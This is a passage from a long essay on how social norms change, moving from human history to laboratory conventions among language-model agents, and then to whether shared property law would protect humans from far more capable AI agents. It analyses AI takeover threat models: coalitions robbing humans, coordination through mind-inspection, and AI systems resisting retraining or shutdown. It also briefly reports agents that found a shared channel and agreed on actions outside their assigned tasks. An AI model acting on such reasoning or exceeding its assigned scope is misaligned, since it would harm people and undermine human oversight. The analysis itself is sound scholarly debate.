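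It also matters whose behaviour people watch. Young describes a study of 70 villages in Bangladesh, where women were more likely to use contraception if more women of their own religion did, but use among women of the other religion made no significant difference. In parts of rural Kenya, women whose friends mostly knew one another were slower than other women to adopt contraception until about 71% of those friends had, and quicker after that. Women may have been learning from their friends' experience as well as responding to their approval, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of norms. But they suggest that a quarter of a country's people can switch without the threshold being reached in most people's own circles.

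### Conventions among language models

Language models let researchers repeat such experiments thousands of times and vary one feature at a time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies of a model play a similar naming game with ten letters. In each encounter, two copies gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each could see its last five encounters, but the instructions didn't mention a larger group. All four models they tested settled on a shared letter, three of them within about 15 rounds.

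The groups favoured some letters even when single copies did not. One version of Llama chose Q and M about equally often in its first two encounters, but by the third it chose M 56% of the time, because it responded differently to a history of Q than to an equivalent history of M. Repeated encounters then magnified this difference. Testing one copy would not have revealed which convention the group was likely to adopt.

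That bias also affected how many committed copies it took to overturn a convention. For one model, a single committed copy in a group of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn the less favoured letter. For another, it took 67% of the group to overturn the favoured one. A third model sometimes abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed copies.

The social scientists Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that nothing in the literature on the game would tell a model which letter to choose. When asked, the models also described a game with a single partner, in which the best strategy was to repeat their first successful choice for ever. If they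 had played that way, different pairs would have stuck to different letters. This answers the objection. But the version of Llama just described kept its letter after 99% of successes and changed it after 97% of failures, and it is not very surprising that such a simple rule leads a group to agree. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how conventions spread than about how much the models understand.

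The threshold varied widely in two follow-up studies. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured it for every pair in a set of eight conventions. In groups built from one DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% could replace one convention with another, but reversing that change took more than 63%. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated networks of 10,000 agents using the recorded tendencies of four models. In the most unequal network, where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median threshold was 3% if the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% if their positions were random, and 35% if they had the fewest.

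Everall and colleagues, by contrast, advise reformers not to rely on highly connected people. The two findings are compatible, because Passaro and colleagues assume that the well-connected agents are already committed. A human reformer would have to persuade such people first, and prominent people have more to lose.

These experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, and the conventions gave no one an advantage. Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that agents can form conventions very quickly. Flint and colleagues mention agents that were meant to run in isolation but discovered a shared channel. They developed conventions for communicating within hours, and within days they agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

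### The families who pledged together

In footbinding, parents bent a young girl's toes back towards the heel and bandaged her feet tightly for five to ten painful years. The custom began among concubines at the Chinese imperial court, spread through the upper classes and became common under the Ming dynasty. Emperors' edicts against it failed because parents still feared that unbound feet would harm their daughters' marriage prospects.

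The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that reformers ended foot-binding by changing the expectations of many families at once. They founded "natural foot societies", whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. They also publicized the harm that binding did.

The second half of the pledge was essential. Suppose 30 families join, each with a son and a daughter. Each daughter then has 29 possible husbands inside the society, even if thousands of families outside it still insist on bound feet. The reformers needed only enough families in one place to form their own marriage market, not a quarter of China. Because the families pledged publicly, each knew that the others had joined and that the others knew it had joined. Cheating was also hard, since nobody could hide a daughter's bound feet from prospective in-laws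 for long.

Foot-binding ended quickly in some places. Mackie cites figures from Dingxian, a rural area south of Beijing, where the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero by 1919. We would expect such a fall if a norm had tipped, but it could have other causes. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that parents bound girls' feet partly to keep them at home spinning and weaving, and that cheap factory cloth made this work worthless. If so, many families may have lost the same reason for binding at about the same time. Pledges could still have helped them stop, but it is hard to tell how much.

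### A test in Sudan

Mackie thought that female genital cutting was a convention of the same kind and public pledges could end it too. Many campaigns in Africa have used this approach. His theory makes a testable prediction. If each family wants to do what the families around it do, nearly every family in a community should cut its daughters or nearly none should. Communities in between should be rare, because they would move quickly towards one extreme or the other.

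In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015), Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Families there traditionally decorate a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, so the researchers could estimate how common cutting was without relying only on what parents told them. Rates varied smoothly across communities, with no gap between high and low rates, and families that cut their daughters lived beside families that did not.

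This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Mackie's theory, in which everyone in a village has about the same threshold. It is weaker evidence against social influence in general, because families may care about a marriage market larger or smaller than the village. They may also differ so much in their views that some stop cutting when few others have, while others continue when most have stopped. In a later model, Efferson, Vogt and the economist Ernst Fehr showed that such differences can greatly reduce the number of people who follow the first converts, even if everyone is somewhat inclined to conform. Campaigners in such a place cannot expect a pledge by a few families to lead most others to stop, and may have to persuade many families one at a time.

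### Duels and driving on the right

Duelling shows how little a ban can achieve by itself. Young reports nine failed attempts to enforce a ban in nineteenth-century France. Men who refused a duel still risked disgrace, and the best witnesses were the duellists' seconds, who had taken part in the crime.

In Britain the norm gave way earlier. In 1843 an army officer killed his brother-in-law, also an officer, in a duel, and the public was outraged. The next year the army changed its Articles of War, the rules that governed officers, so that an officer could lose his commission for duelling. The army also declared in the new rules that it suited honourable men to apologise for a wrong and to accept an apology. An officer could cite these rules when he declined a challenge and expect his fellow officers to know them. Within about a decade, duelling had practically disappeared from Britain. Some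 American states barred duellists from public office, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig has suggested that this helped in a similar way, because a gentleman could refuse to fight on the grounds that he had a duty to remain eligible to serve.

These changes coincided with a broader shift in attitudes, so the new rules may have hastened the end of duelling without causing it. No single event made it clear to all gentlemen at once that they could safely refuse a challenge.

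Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right was such an event. Its neighbours Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. In a referendum in 1955, 83% of voters opposed a change. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the government spent four years preparing for it, with new road signs, rebuilt junctions and a huge publicity campaign that included a hit song. At 4:50 in the morning on Sunday 3 September 1967, the few vehicles still allowed on the roads stopped. They moved to the right-hand side, waited until five o'clock and drove on.

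Everyone switched together, so no driver had to wait for a threshold number of others to go first. Each driver knew the date, knew that the others knew it, and could see them moving over. Most people had voted against the change, but even a driver who still thought it foolish was safer on the right once the others moved there at five o'clock. Legislation could work without changing anyone's opinion because drivers care mainly about matching one another. A Frenchman who refused a duel after a ban, by contrast, still had to live among people who might despise him for refusing.

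### When people enforce the law and when they ignore it

Many laws depend on ordinary people to report those who break them. In the model that economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson present in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (2017), people who obey a law have a reason to report partners who don't, but law-breakers do not report each other. A law that conflicts strongly with existing norms can therefore leave few people willing to report violations.

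In a simplified version, a firm that breaks the law is fined 40 if its business partner reports it, and only law-abiding partners report violations. Suppose obeying a strict new law costs firms between 0 and 60, with costs spread evenly over that range. Even if every firm at first expects the others to obey, only the two-thirds with costs below 40 will. The expected fine then falls to two-thirds of 40, or about 27, so only 44% obey. That lowers the expected fine again, and the share that obeys keeps falling until almost no firm does.

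If the law were milder and cost at most 20 to obey, every firm would comply as long as it expected at least half of the others to. A government could reach the strict standard by passing three mild laws in succession, provided that firms adjusted to each one before the next. Acemoglu and Jackson likewise conclude that gradual tightening can be more effective than a sudden strict law. They also find that a strict law can make the people who break it behave worse than before, even if it restrains those who obey.

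Sweden's sudden change succeeded, but this is consistent with the case for gradual laws. Driving on the left after the change was dangerous in itself, so the law hardly needed anyone to report offenders. Gradual change would have been disastrous, since drivers cannot safely switch sides a few at a time. Gradual laws make more sense where small steps are possible and people still benefit from the old behaviour.

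### Stepping stones that become resting places

People can also change a norm in smaller steps, without a legislature. In *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025) report that in Somalia a less severe form of genital cutting (Sunna) has almost completely replaced the more severe Pharaonic form. They argue that whether such an intermediate practice helps to end a harmful norm or becomes the new norm depends on how the benefits of each step compare with the social penalties for taking it.

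Suppose a family loses 2 if it differs from its neighbours by one step and 6 if it differs by two. The harmful practice is worth 0 to the family, and abandoning it is worth 5. Abandoning it alone puts the family two steps from its neighbours, so nobody does it, because the loss of 6 exceeds the gain of 5. If there is also a milder practice one step away, worth 2.5, a family gains 0.5 by adopting it first, so everyone moves to it. From there, a family that abandons the practice altogether gains another 2.5 and loses 2, so people take the second step as well.

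But suppose the milder practice is worth 3 and full abandonment only 4. Families still take the first step. The second now brings an extra benefit of only 1 for a penalty of 2, so they stop halfway. A compromise that removes most of the harm leaves little reason to go further. Something similar may have happened with duelling. Young cites a model by Sam Jindani suggesting that the custom developed differently in France and England partly because French duels killed fewer people.

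A compromise may be a poor route to further change even where it doesn't reduce the benefit of going further. Flint and colleagues looked for intermediate conventions that could help move their language models from one convention to another equally good one. Some let a committed minority establish a convention that no minority could have established directly. But fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate convention reduced the total number of committed agents needed. In some other cases, a minority could succeed with fewer members by briefly promoting an intermediate convention and then switching to the one it wanted. If it waited too long, the whole group could settle on the intermediate one.

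A legislature has an advantage in changing a norm by stages because it can keep tightening the law. When people adopt a milder custom without legislation, there may be nobody responsible for organising the next step, and the campaigners who organised the first may have stopped campaigning.

### What makes change quick

Most of the delay in these cases came before the tipping point. Once enough people had switched, the others had good reasons to follow and often did so quickly. The delay was shortest when people could switch together and see that others had done so. A government can arrange this for a whole country if matching others is nearly all that people care about, as with which side of the road to drive on. Otherwise, it helps if a small group can leave the old norm together and meet most of its needs among its own members, as the families in the natural foot societies could.

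Change was slowest when the first people to abandon a norm had to face everyone who still followed it, particularly if the law relied on those followers for enforcement. More information about what others were doing did not always help, since it could just confirm that nobody had changed. A poll, a pledge or an announced date worked better because it gave people a reason to expect change before it happened.

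A joint switch takes time to organise, even when the change itself is quick. Swedish drivers switched to the other side of the road in ten minutes, but only after four years of preparation.

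## Would shared law protect people among far more capable AI agents?

Because shared norms are hard to change, they protect people who could not defend themselves. In rich countries, retired people own a great deal and do little paid work, and younger people could easily overpower them. Yet nobody expects the young to seize retirees' savings, partly because so many people would have to turn on them at once. Several writers have asked whether humans could be protected in the same way among AI agents that did nearly all the work and were far more capable than any human. If property is safe because everyone expects everyone else to respect it, owners might not need to be strong or useful to keep it.

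### Retiring among robots

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people worried about future machines should care less about giving them the right values and more about sharing a good law with them. He compared this to choosing a country to move to. Emigrants want to earn a living without fear of violence or theft, and care much less how the inhabitants answer surveys about values. Retirees need even less from a country because they have no labour to sell. Hanson expected people to be in the same position as retirees once machines became vastly more capable than people. He thought people could then live comfortably on what they owned if the machines kept the peace with them through the same law they used among themselves.

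It matters that humans and machines share the same law, because machines could repeal a separate law protecting humans without losing anything themselves. They would have more to lose by breaking a rule that also protected their own property.

Some readers asked why the machines would not exterminate everyone. Hanson replied the next day in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* that everyone else could already agree to kill retirees or the idle rich, and they don't. Organising such an attack takes a lot of effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. Success would also make the next attack easier to organise, so everyone else would have reason to be afraid. And victims who live and work among other people would hear of the plan early, and could retaliate against whoever proposed it or suggest a different victim.

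Hanson first made this argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about copies of human minds running on computers. He observed that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, because blond people might be next and because short people have tall friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore thought uploaded minds should work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

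### Why a law-keeping majority is hard to turn

The AI researcher Katja Grace at first doubted that law could restrain agents much stronger than people, but partly changed her mind after working out how it could. She imagined a large group in which no member is more powerful than all the others combined. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, but under law nearly everyone is committed to helping the victim of any attack, so a strong agent that robs a weak one faces a much stronger majority. Very weak owners would depend completely on this collective enforcement. The convention that newcomers yield to possessors would not protect them, since a newcomer who is almost sure to win a fight has no reason to yield.

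To rob the weak safely, a coalition would have to persuade agents holding most of the power to abandon their commitment. Grace thought this would be hard even for agents with nothing like human psychology, because plotters risk punishment. Suppose one of 100 equally powerful agents wants to rob a minority and needs 50 recruits. If each agent it approaches has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, it has only about an 8% chance of recruiting all 50 without being reported, even if every agent that doesn't report it agrees to join. But if three agents held most of the power, one would need to recruit only the other two, and would succeed about 90% of the time.

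Grace's other reason was that each successful robbery makes the next one more likely. After a majority has robbed one minority, everyone has more reason to expect others to join in next time. Some members of that majority will therefore expect to be victims later, which gives them a reason to refuse to join the first robbery.

A little algebra shows how much fear this takes. Suppose people own a share h of all property, and the robbers divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each robber's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). If the robbery also creates a chance p that the robber will later lose everything, joining pays on average only when

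(1 − p)/(1 − h) > 1, which means p < h.

If people own 2% of everything, a chance (p) of just over 2% that the same will later be done to the robbers is enough to deter the robbery, even before counting losses from the fighting. If people own 60%, p would have to be over 60%. On this argument, people would be safest when they owned little. But if the robbers are sure that nobody will ever do the same to them, p is zero and even a small prize is worth taking. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about how large p is.

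### Property as a focal point

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi connects this reasoning to Schelling's. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI labs, so his employer has a commercial interest in AI development.

Assadi argues that secure property is a focal point in a coordination game, and that it doesn't depend on affection, shared values or a balance of force. AI agents that owned things would rely on it too. If some of them killed people and took their property, every other agent would have to wonder whether it was next. Agents that feared this would work and invest less, leaving less for the robbers to buy. Assadi therefore proposes that AI systems with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. He thinks this could restrain even an AI that cared only about paperclips, provided it could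 not seize power alone. Working, investing its wages and buying paperclips might get it more of them than a risky revolution would.

One of Assadi's illustrations is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the resulting war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that taking everything from Alaskans would destroy trust in property everywhere else. He acknowledges that this is a thought experiment, and it cannot show which of several reasons matters most. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, pointed out that Alaskans would fight back and that other Americans can easily imagine themselves in an Alaskan's place. Both of these reasons might be absent if AI agents were deciding whether to take humans' property.

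Assadi's historical evidence comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%. He gave no source or starting year for these figures. Even if they are right, we can't tell from them how much of the collapse the policy caused, because Russia was also fighting a civil war. If the figures start before the First World War, some of the decline also came before the seizures began.

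More basically, the comparison is weak because humans in Assadi's scenario produce nothing. The Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, who then had less reason to produce. Robbing the humans in the scenario would reduce output only if it frightened the agents that do the work, and War Communism is not evidence that it would.

### If people still have something to sell

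In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose similar rights for a different reason. They start from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that made it. The company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and a capable system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by attacking. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if either side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case.

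Courts can, however, enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. Let V be each side's total gain from a long series of exchanges.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5,000 | V, V |

After 1,667 exchanges V is more than 5,000, so neither side gains by attacking a partner who wants to trade. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing. The contracts have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. If V is 6,000, each side should trade only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If V is 9,000, that threshold falls to 20%.

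Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is too optimistic. With a discount factor of δ, even an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking a peaceful partner only if δ is above 0.9994. If each exchange had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, trading would be worth 3,000, less than attacking. They also keep the prize for attacking fixed, although trade makes both sides richer and gives each more to seize.

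Salib and Goldstein's argument also needs the exchanges to continue indefinitely. If both sides knew when people would run out of things to sell, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the last exchange, and therefore none in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Two building firms that know which contract is their last face the same problem. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for much longer than many expect. Suppose an AI could inspect a data centre in an hour, but would earn $1,000 by spending that hour on research. A person who needs ten hours and charges $20 an hour would do the inspection for $200, leaving the AI $800 better off. Economists call this comparative advantage. It stops helping the person once the AI can run another copy of itself, or build a robot, to do the job for less than $200. If that alternative costs less than a person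 needs to live on, the person can't live on any wage the AI would be willing to pay.

Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. In one experiment they describe, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The effect appeared without personal contact, but the voters were still people deciding how to treat other people.

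The underlying intuition, as Salib said in episode 44 of AXRP (2025), is that how AI systems treat people will depend partly on how people treat them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that legal rights could encourage honesty. An AI at its owner's mercy has an incentive to hide any goals the owner would dislike, but with legal rights it could bargain openly for what it wanted.

In Assadi's scenario, people live on income from land and shares, so his argument does not depend on AI agents wanting human labour. He also thinks that paying AI systems wages would give companies a reason to make them safer, since a company could recover its training costs only from an AI that was willing to hand over part of its earnings. Filan objected that a company able to arrange this could presumably get the AI to do whatever else it wanted, so there would be little need for property rights. Assadi replied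 that the values of later AI systems might drift from those of the first ones, and people would need the protection then.

### Why not rob only the useless?

Filan's main objection was that AI agents could draw a line between those who do useful work and those who don't. Robbing humans would then not threaten a working AI.

Assadi answered that every AI might cross that line one day. Newer systems will make today's best ones obsolete, and an obsolete AI with savings will be in the same position as a human. Today's best systems therefore have a reason to oppose a rule that the useless may lose their property. Filan asked about AI agents that could be upgraded indefinitely and so would never become obsolete. Assadi suggested that people might be upgraded too, and that the strongest agents would still have to worry about how the weaker ones reacted. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, people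 receive 5 of it as owners, and weaker AI agents do 40% of the work. If the strongest agents took the 5 and the frightened weaker ones then worked one-eighth less, output would fall by 5, cancelling the gain.

Filan and Assadi were both guessing about technology that does not exist. Filan thought that the strongest agents might kill the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an incentive that human conquerors never had. Assadi replied that the weaker agents could threaten to wreck their own hardware. He added that some jobs might always suit small, cheap systems, so the conquerors would have to rebuild the ones they had destroyed.

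The argument from obsolescence also assumes that an ageing AI wants to keep its own property. It might prefer to give everything to a newer system with the same goals, and then it would have no property to protect when it became obsolete. The argument also assumes that other agents would treat taking property from humans as a precedent for taking it from anyone who cannot work. They could instead read the precedent narrowly, as a court might, and apply it only to humans, which would not worry an AI that expected to become obsolete.

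If AI agents controlled taxation, they could lawfully raise taxes on land and savings until anyone without wages lost everything. A working agent would have less to fear from this than from a massacre, because it could pay the tax out of its earnings. The usual objection is that another group could later use the same kind of tax against the agents that introduced it. That might deter an agent that lived mainly on its investments, but not one that lived on its wages.

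### Hens, pigs and a city owned by mice

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argue that the precedent would not be broad. Their example, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a farmer who takes eggs from his hens. He does not get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours do not start locking up their tools. AI agents could likewise respect one another's property while ignoring ours, and see no contradiction in it. In the terms used above, p would be close to zero.

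Assadi's first answer is that people don't trade with animals mainly because animals can't understand an offer. In an example he borrows from Grace, ants could clean the insides of pipes for us if we could explain the job and the pay. Humans, by contrast, can already make and understand contracts. Filan replies that AI agents might come to rely on arrangements that humans could not understand. Assadi responds that people already live with such gaps in understanding. An ice cream seller on a beach may understand very little of how Amazon organises its business, but Amazon does not take his stall.

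The ice-cream seller is safe from Amazon because he lives under a state whose voters, police and judges are people like him, and they would punish a company that robbed him. The example shows that very unequal parties can live under one law when a third party enforces it for both. But it leaves open who would enforce the law for humans if AI agents held nearly all the power.

Filan also observed that animals can understand a simpler rule, that nobody should kill them, and that people kill pigs anyway. If fear of precedent were a strong motive, people might spare pigs in the hope that stronger beings would one day spare humans. Assadi replied that animals kill too, so there is no mutual restraint to preserve, and that most people have never imagined more powerful successors, whereas AI agents will know that better AI is coming. Filan's impression was that vegetarians are more common among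 people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority. If that is right, it suggests that people who do expect more powerful successors seldom treat weaker creatures well to set a precedent. Unlike pigs, though, humans would be part of a shared legal system.

MIRI's other example is a city where humans and mice share a legal system. The laws give most of the property to the mice and require the humans to obey decisions that the mice make by running across a board marked with options. Nobody can say when or how this arrangement would end, but MIRI considers it easy to predict that the humans would eventually hold nearly all the power.

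This prediction seems right, but the mice differ from Assadi's human investors. They cannot complain to a court, hire a lawyer or notice that somebody has cheated them. They also govern the city and own most of it, so humans would gain enormously by overthrowing them. Assadi expects AI agents to earn and invest until they own most of the world's property, leaving people with a much smaller share. Humans would have less reason to overthrow mice that owned 2% of the city's property and governed nobody. Even so, the mice would probably keep their share only if enough humans wanted them to.

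Humans now own nearly everything, so AI agents would be most tempted to take human property if they became powerful enough to do so before acquiring much of their own.

### What conquerors left to the conquered

Assadi argues that stronger societies have taken everything from weaker ones less often than people think. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and the royal family of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. According to a story Assadi tells, the Mongols planned to kill the population of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

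These cases are less reassuring than they look because the conquered were still useful. In the story, the Chinese survived because they could pay taxes, and Assadi says that conquerors kept local rulers because it made a country easier to run. This supports Salib and Goldstein's argument, which depends on people having something to offer, more than Assadi's, which is meant to work when they have nothing.

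The Cherokee are a harder case for both. According to Assadi, President Thomas Jefferson's policy was to have Native Americans switch from hunting to modern farming, which needed much less land, so that the United States could take most of the remaining land through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration broke the treaties and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal went ahead.

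Assadi, who says he is not an expert on this history, blames the Cherokee removal on racism and too few police to keep settlers out. He argues that it was irrational even on selfish grounds, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and fought longer and costlier wars. But his focal-point argument implies that white farmers should have feared for their own farms after seeing the government break its word to the Cherokee, and he does not suggest that they did. The farmers seem to have regarded the Cherokee as a separate case, which is how MIRI expects AI agents to regard humans.

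Fear does sometimes spread from victims to others. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. An imprisoned merchant's lenders could not get their money back, so foreigners became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. The harm spread because the victims owed money to people outside their group, which supports Hanson's advice about integration. Yet the Inquisition continued, since it kept what it seized while the whole country bore the cost, and the king and nobles could do little to stop it.

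Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the conquerors. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had lost many technologies, though the extent of the loss is disputed. British settlers fought the Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century and moved the survivors to a small island, where most died. Assadi stresses that the technological gap was enormous, that the Tasmanians had no central authority to negotiate with, and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

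AI agents might eventually be further ahead of humans than the settlers were of the Tasmanians. Assadi answers that humans and AI agents would by then have lived under the same property system for a long time. The Cherokee had also begun to join the Americans' system, but they joined it as a separate nation with separate rights, and those in control of the government wanted their land. The case suggests that treaties and similar institutions are not enough to protect a weaker group, which probably also needs allies among those who hold power.

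Assadi thinks giving AI agents property rights would reduce the danger to people but not eliminate it. He told AXRP that he would put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at roughly 5% to 10% if AI agents had such rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. He also expects future wars in which some people lose some of their property. These are personal guesses, and the historical cases can't support numbers this precise.

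### What would be left without sympathy

All this evidence comes from humans, who often care about one another. Grace pointed out that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it safely. So we can't tell whether law or kindness keeps the majority from robbing left-handed people. She thought a better test was how societies treat people the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. Societies often treat them terribly. Grace's impression was that they usually still fare much better than they would without law, but she had not studied the question closely.

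The example of retirees has the same problem. Young people leave retirees' savings alone partly because a general attack on the old would be hard to organise, but also because they love their parents and expect to be old themselves. The difficulty of organising an attack might carry over to AI agents, but their affection for people would have to come from training. Assadi thinks AI systems may well be fond of humans, at least at first, but he doesn't want his argument to depend on it. He tries to replace the third motive, the expectation of growing old, with his point about obsolescence.

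He has one good piece of evidence that respect for property is not simply a human instinct. According to the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, hunter-gatherers make a successful hunter hand over his kill to the group. If he refuses, they ridicule him, then shun him, and may eventually kill him. Humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history, so strong property rights probably depend more on institutions and expectations than on innate feelings. AI agents without human feelings might therefore maintain property rights too. But the same evidence shows that a group can live for a very long time under a rule that lets it take from individuals. Even if AI agents need some rule to prevent fighting, that rule would not necessarily protect what people own.

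AI agents may also need rules less than we do. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), traces the value of law to human limits: people can process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits would have less reason to value law. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational agents can fail to reach agreements, because they may have reasons to hide what they know and may be unable to commit to keeping a promise. He argues that as long as AI agents have to predict one another's actions from past behaviour, they will have a reason to care what a robbery would lead the others to expect.

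## When fast capability growth would stop the norms from binding

An AI agent that expects to deal with the same agents for years has a reason not to rob anyone. That reason is stronger when the agent could take little now compared with what it would lose later, and when it expects the present order to last. Rapid growth in capabilities can change both conditions.

### A test for keeping a norm

The following test is only an illustration. Suppose an agent can gain G once by breaking a norm, and then loses L in every later period because others punish it or stop trading with it. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δL + δ²L + δ³L + … today, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). The agent keeps the norm as long as

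δL/(1 − δ) > G.

The two building firms made the same calculation when they decided whether to undercut each other. If L is 10 and δ is 0.9, the future losses are worth 90, so the agent keeps the norm unless it could gain more than 90 by breaking it.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance each period that the present order will end regardless of what it does. The agent would then have no trade or protection left to lose, so its effective discount factor falls to 0.45 and the limit on G falls to 4.5/0.55, or about 8. A gain less than a tenth as large as before is now enough to tempt the agent, even though it is no stronger and the others are just as willing to punish it. Ellickson suspected a similar effect among whaling captains who expected to leave whaling. Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling, because agents who expect a collapse take what they can and so bring it closer.

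Growth does not always have this effect. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What the agent expects | Largest gain it would give up to keep the norm |
|---|---|
| A loss of 10 in every later period | 90 |
| A loss that grows by 5% per period along with the economy | 164 |
| A loss that starts ten periods later because others react slowly | 31 |
| A loss that halves each period because the agent needs others less and less | 16 |
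| A 50% chance each period that the order ends anyway | 8 |

A fast-growing economy gives its members more to lose, which strengthens the norm. But growth weakens the norm if it lets an agent do without the others or act long before they can respond. An agent in the fourth row might behave well for years and then stop, so observers could learn little from its good record about what it would do once it no longer needed anyone.

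### An agent stronger than everyone else

If one agent could defeat all the others combined and make whatever it used to buy from them, L would be zero. Assadi accepts that his argument for property rights fails in this case. An AI that could kill everyone and develop nanotechnology within three days would have no selfish reason to leave anyone's property alone.

He regards this as one of three arrangements that could replace the existing system of property. In the first, a single superintelligent agent would own everything. In the second, only agents with superhuman skill at coordination would own property. In the third, all AI agents would own property and no humans would. Each is a possible focal point, and his argument works only if the AI agents would lose more than they would gain by moving to any of them.

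The likelihood of the first arrangement depends partly on how one counts agents. MIRI's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* counts any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if it does not seriously compete with itself. On this definition, a million copies of one model that all want the same thing are one agent. An economy could therefore seem to contain millions of agents but have hardly any that would punish the rest. MIRI considers it hard to predict whether one AI will come to dominate, but objects to plans that rely on there being several rivals.

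### Agents that can switch together cheaply

A law-abiding majority is hard to turn partly because plotters cannot tell who would report them. In the earlier example, a plotter who needed 50 recruits, each with a 5% chance of reporting the plot, succeeded about 8% of the time. If the plotter could first look inside each candidate's mind, and so cut each recruit's chance of reporting to 0.1%, it would succeed about 95% of the time.

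MIRI thinks AI agents may be able to do this by inspecting each other's minds for honesty, or by redesigning themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy. Two agents might also supervise the building of a third that both trust to represent them. MIRI argues that people could not join such deals because we could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat us.

Assadi expects AI agents to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so two agents that exchanged all their internal parameters might still be unable to predict each other's actions. He finds a jointly built enforcer, or "treaty bot", more interesting. But one side could hide a back door in it during construction, and a less sophisticated partner might be unable to check for one.

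In his interview with Assadi on AXRP, Filan argued that people have probably not discovered every important way of cooperating. Humans were the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and it would be a strange coincidence if the first were also the best possible. Their clearest example of a better method was simulation. An agent considering going into business with another could run an accurate copy of the other agent through a thousand situations to see whether it would commit fraud. Assadi agreed that this would be useful, but noted that it might also work on digital copies of human minds. He also thought that people might be safe even after such a leap in cooperation if the agents who had made it expected a further leap that might leave them behind, or still needed agents who had not made it. Filan pointed out that the leaps would presumably run out one day.

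No experiment can yet settle how well very advanced agents could read each other. Inspection would help robbers, but agents who wanted to keep the law could also use it to find plotters early and to prove in advance that they would punish any robbery. Easier coordination makes an equilibrium easier both to leave and to defend. Either way, people would lose the protection they now get from the difficulty of organising an attack, and would depend more on whether the agents wanted to include them.

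### A line that everyone can see

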